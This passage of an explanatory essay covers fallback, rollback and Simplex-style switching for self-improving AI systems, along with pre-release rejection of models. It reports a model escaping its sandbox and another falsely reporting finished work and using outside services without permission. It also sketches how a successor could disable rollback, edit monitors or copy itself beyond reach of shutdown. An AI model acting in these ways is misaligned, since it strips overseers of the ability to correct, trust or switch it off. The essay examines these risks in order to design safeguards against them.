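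The fallback also has to pass the current tests. For each of the 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues looked up the last program that had passed every test before the rules changed. Under the new rules, 20 of these programs acted without permission and another 15 failed in other ways. If no archived program passes, the system can pause. In another 24 histories, the researchers introduced a rule that made every existing program wrong, including the original. The language model found a correct program in one round in 23 of these histories and in two rounds in the other, so a pause would have been short.

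The original program was also a better starting point for repairs. After the first group of language models edited the faulty programs for six rounds, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe. When they edited the original instead, only one was unsafe. Two stronger models repaired nearly all the programs either way.

These precautions reduced the gains from self-improvement but did not eliminate them. In 288 series that began with limited testing and had no fallback, the final programs cost 60.9 per cent less to run than the originals, but only 193 were fully correct. With full testing from the start, all 288 were correct and the saving was 43.4 per cent. With fallback to a version that passed the current tests, all 288 were correct and the saving was 43.5 per cent. These figures exclude the cost of testing, which exceeds the saving if each version handles only one batch of work. If each version handles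 100 batches, the total cost including tests is about 35 per cent below the original's.

The experimental conditions favour fallback in some ways. Permission is either granted or not, the tests gave correct results, and most of the series had a correct original to return to. Nobody has a version of a large language model known to be correct in this sense. The programs also could not interfere with the decision to replace them.

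### The Simplex architecture

In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues developed a design for control systems that has a trustworthy fallback built in, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software while it was running. This *Simplex architecture* has three parts:

- A complex controller performs well, but nobody has verified it.
- A simple controller performs less well, but engineers have proved that it can keep the system safe from any state in a known *recoverable region*.
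- A switch, which engineers also verify, checks the system at short intervals and hands control to the simple controller before the system can leave that region.

The complex controller handles nearly all of the control, but the proof covers only the other two parts. Engineers can therefore replace the complex controller with an untested version without losing the guarantee.

Suppose a delivery vehicle is approaching a wall at 10 metres per second and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second per second. It needs 10 metres to stop. The switch must hand control to the simple controller before the wall is that close, because the complex controller otherwise stays in charge until the next check and may accelerate. If the vehicle can gain at most 2 metres per second each second and the switch checks ten times a second, the vehicle could cover about 1 metre and reach 10.2 metres per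 second before the next check. It would then need 10.4 metres to stop, so the switch must act if the wall is closer than about 11.4 metres. If it checked only once a second, it would have to act at 25.4 metres.

The untested version always acts for some time before anything can stop it, so the designer has to know the worst it could do in that time. Physics limits this for the vehicle, but a software agent can erase a disk with one command, and no safety margin like a braking distance can prevent that. Its designers can block such commands with a filter, or delay their effects by holding outgoing emails for an hour and moving deleted files to a recovery folder. A delay gives the switch time to act, but only against harms that the designers thought to delay.

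For AI systems this interval is often long. Google's canary service usually needs at least five minutes of data for a verdict. OpenAI can stop research models within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An agent that issues ten commands a second could issue 350 in that time, on top of whatever it did before the instruction.

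The planner that manages an account fits Simplex well, because the recoverable region is a range of balances and the simple controller only has to stop spending. For an AI that gives advice or does research, nobody can define the region. The fallback is also less certain, because an earlier language model is no simpler than its successor and nobody has verified it either. Pausing is safe for an agent that writes code but not for one balancing a power grid.

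### Refusing a version before release

A new model also acts before its release, because its developers run it during training and testing. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly sets out safeguards for research in sandboxes, closely monitored use inside the company, and public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before they continue it.

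In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, wrote that the company's tests found the model better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to proceed without asking the user's permission, at times using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

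If OpenAI had simply adopted whichever version finished more tasks, it would have approved this model. It rejected the model because separate tests comparing it with its predecessor revealed problems with honesty and with staying within its permissions. A canary release would have been a poor way to find these faults. A user who believes a false report of finished work has no reason to complain, and withdrawing the model would not undo what it had already done in someone else's system. OpenAI gave up the model's gain in completed tasks but exposed no customers to its faults. Rejecting a model this way depends on the faults appearing in tests, and they may not appear if the model can tell it is being tested.

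Developers can also release a model gradually by choosing who gets it. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 by approving access customer by customer. Known customers are easier to question and cut off than the users behind a random 1 per cent of requests, but they may use the model differently from everyone else.

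### When rollback fails

Rollback restores a program, but not everything the program has changed. If the successor has published private data or made a payment, the old version can't undo that. The successor may also have saved its files in a format the old version can't read, or left false entries in a memory the old version will rely on. Restoring last month's data along with last month's program fixes the files and memory, but loses a month of good work.

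A faulty judge leaves more to undo, because every change it approved becomes doubtful. If the system adopts one change a week and takes six months to discover the fault, it has about 26 changes to reconsider. To do that, it needs a copy of the old judge, the old test sets and a record of each change. Some of the later changes may not work without the earlier ones.

A successor may also be able to prevent its own removal by disabling the rollback, if it can write to where the old version is stored, edit the monitor or control the tool that assigns work. It might do this even without any wish to survive. A successor designed to save disk space might delete old versions because nothing seems to use them, and a planner might treat its own replacement as an obstacle because it can't finish its task once it is switched off. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct or replace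 it. Corrigibility is hard to test on a copy, since a sandbox may offer no real opportunity to resist. GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of using outside services without permission would be especially worrying in a system that people wanted to withdraw, because a successor with an account on someone else's computers could run a copy of itself where its developers couldn't switch it off.

Designers can make it harder for the successor to resist rollback by keeping the old version, the monitor and the switch on machines that the successor can't write to. They can also make the successor's access to work expire every few minutes unless the monitor renews it, so that disabling the monitor would end that access. These measures have to be in place before the successor gets its first real request.

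When a system replaces its judge, the old judge should keep the power to reverse the change during a trial period, because the new one can't be relied on to assess its own adoption. But if the trial never ends, the system has not really adopted the new judge. How long the trial should last depends on how long a bad judge's mistakes take to appear, and nobody has the records to estimate that.
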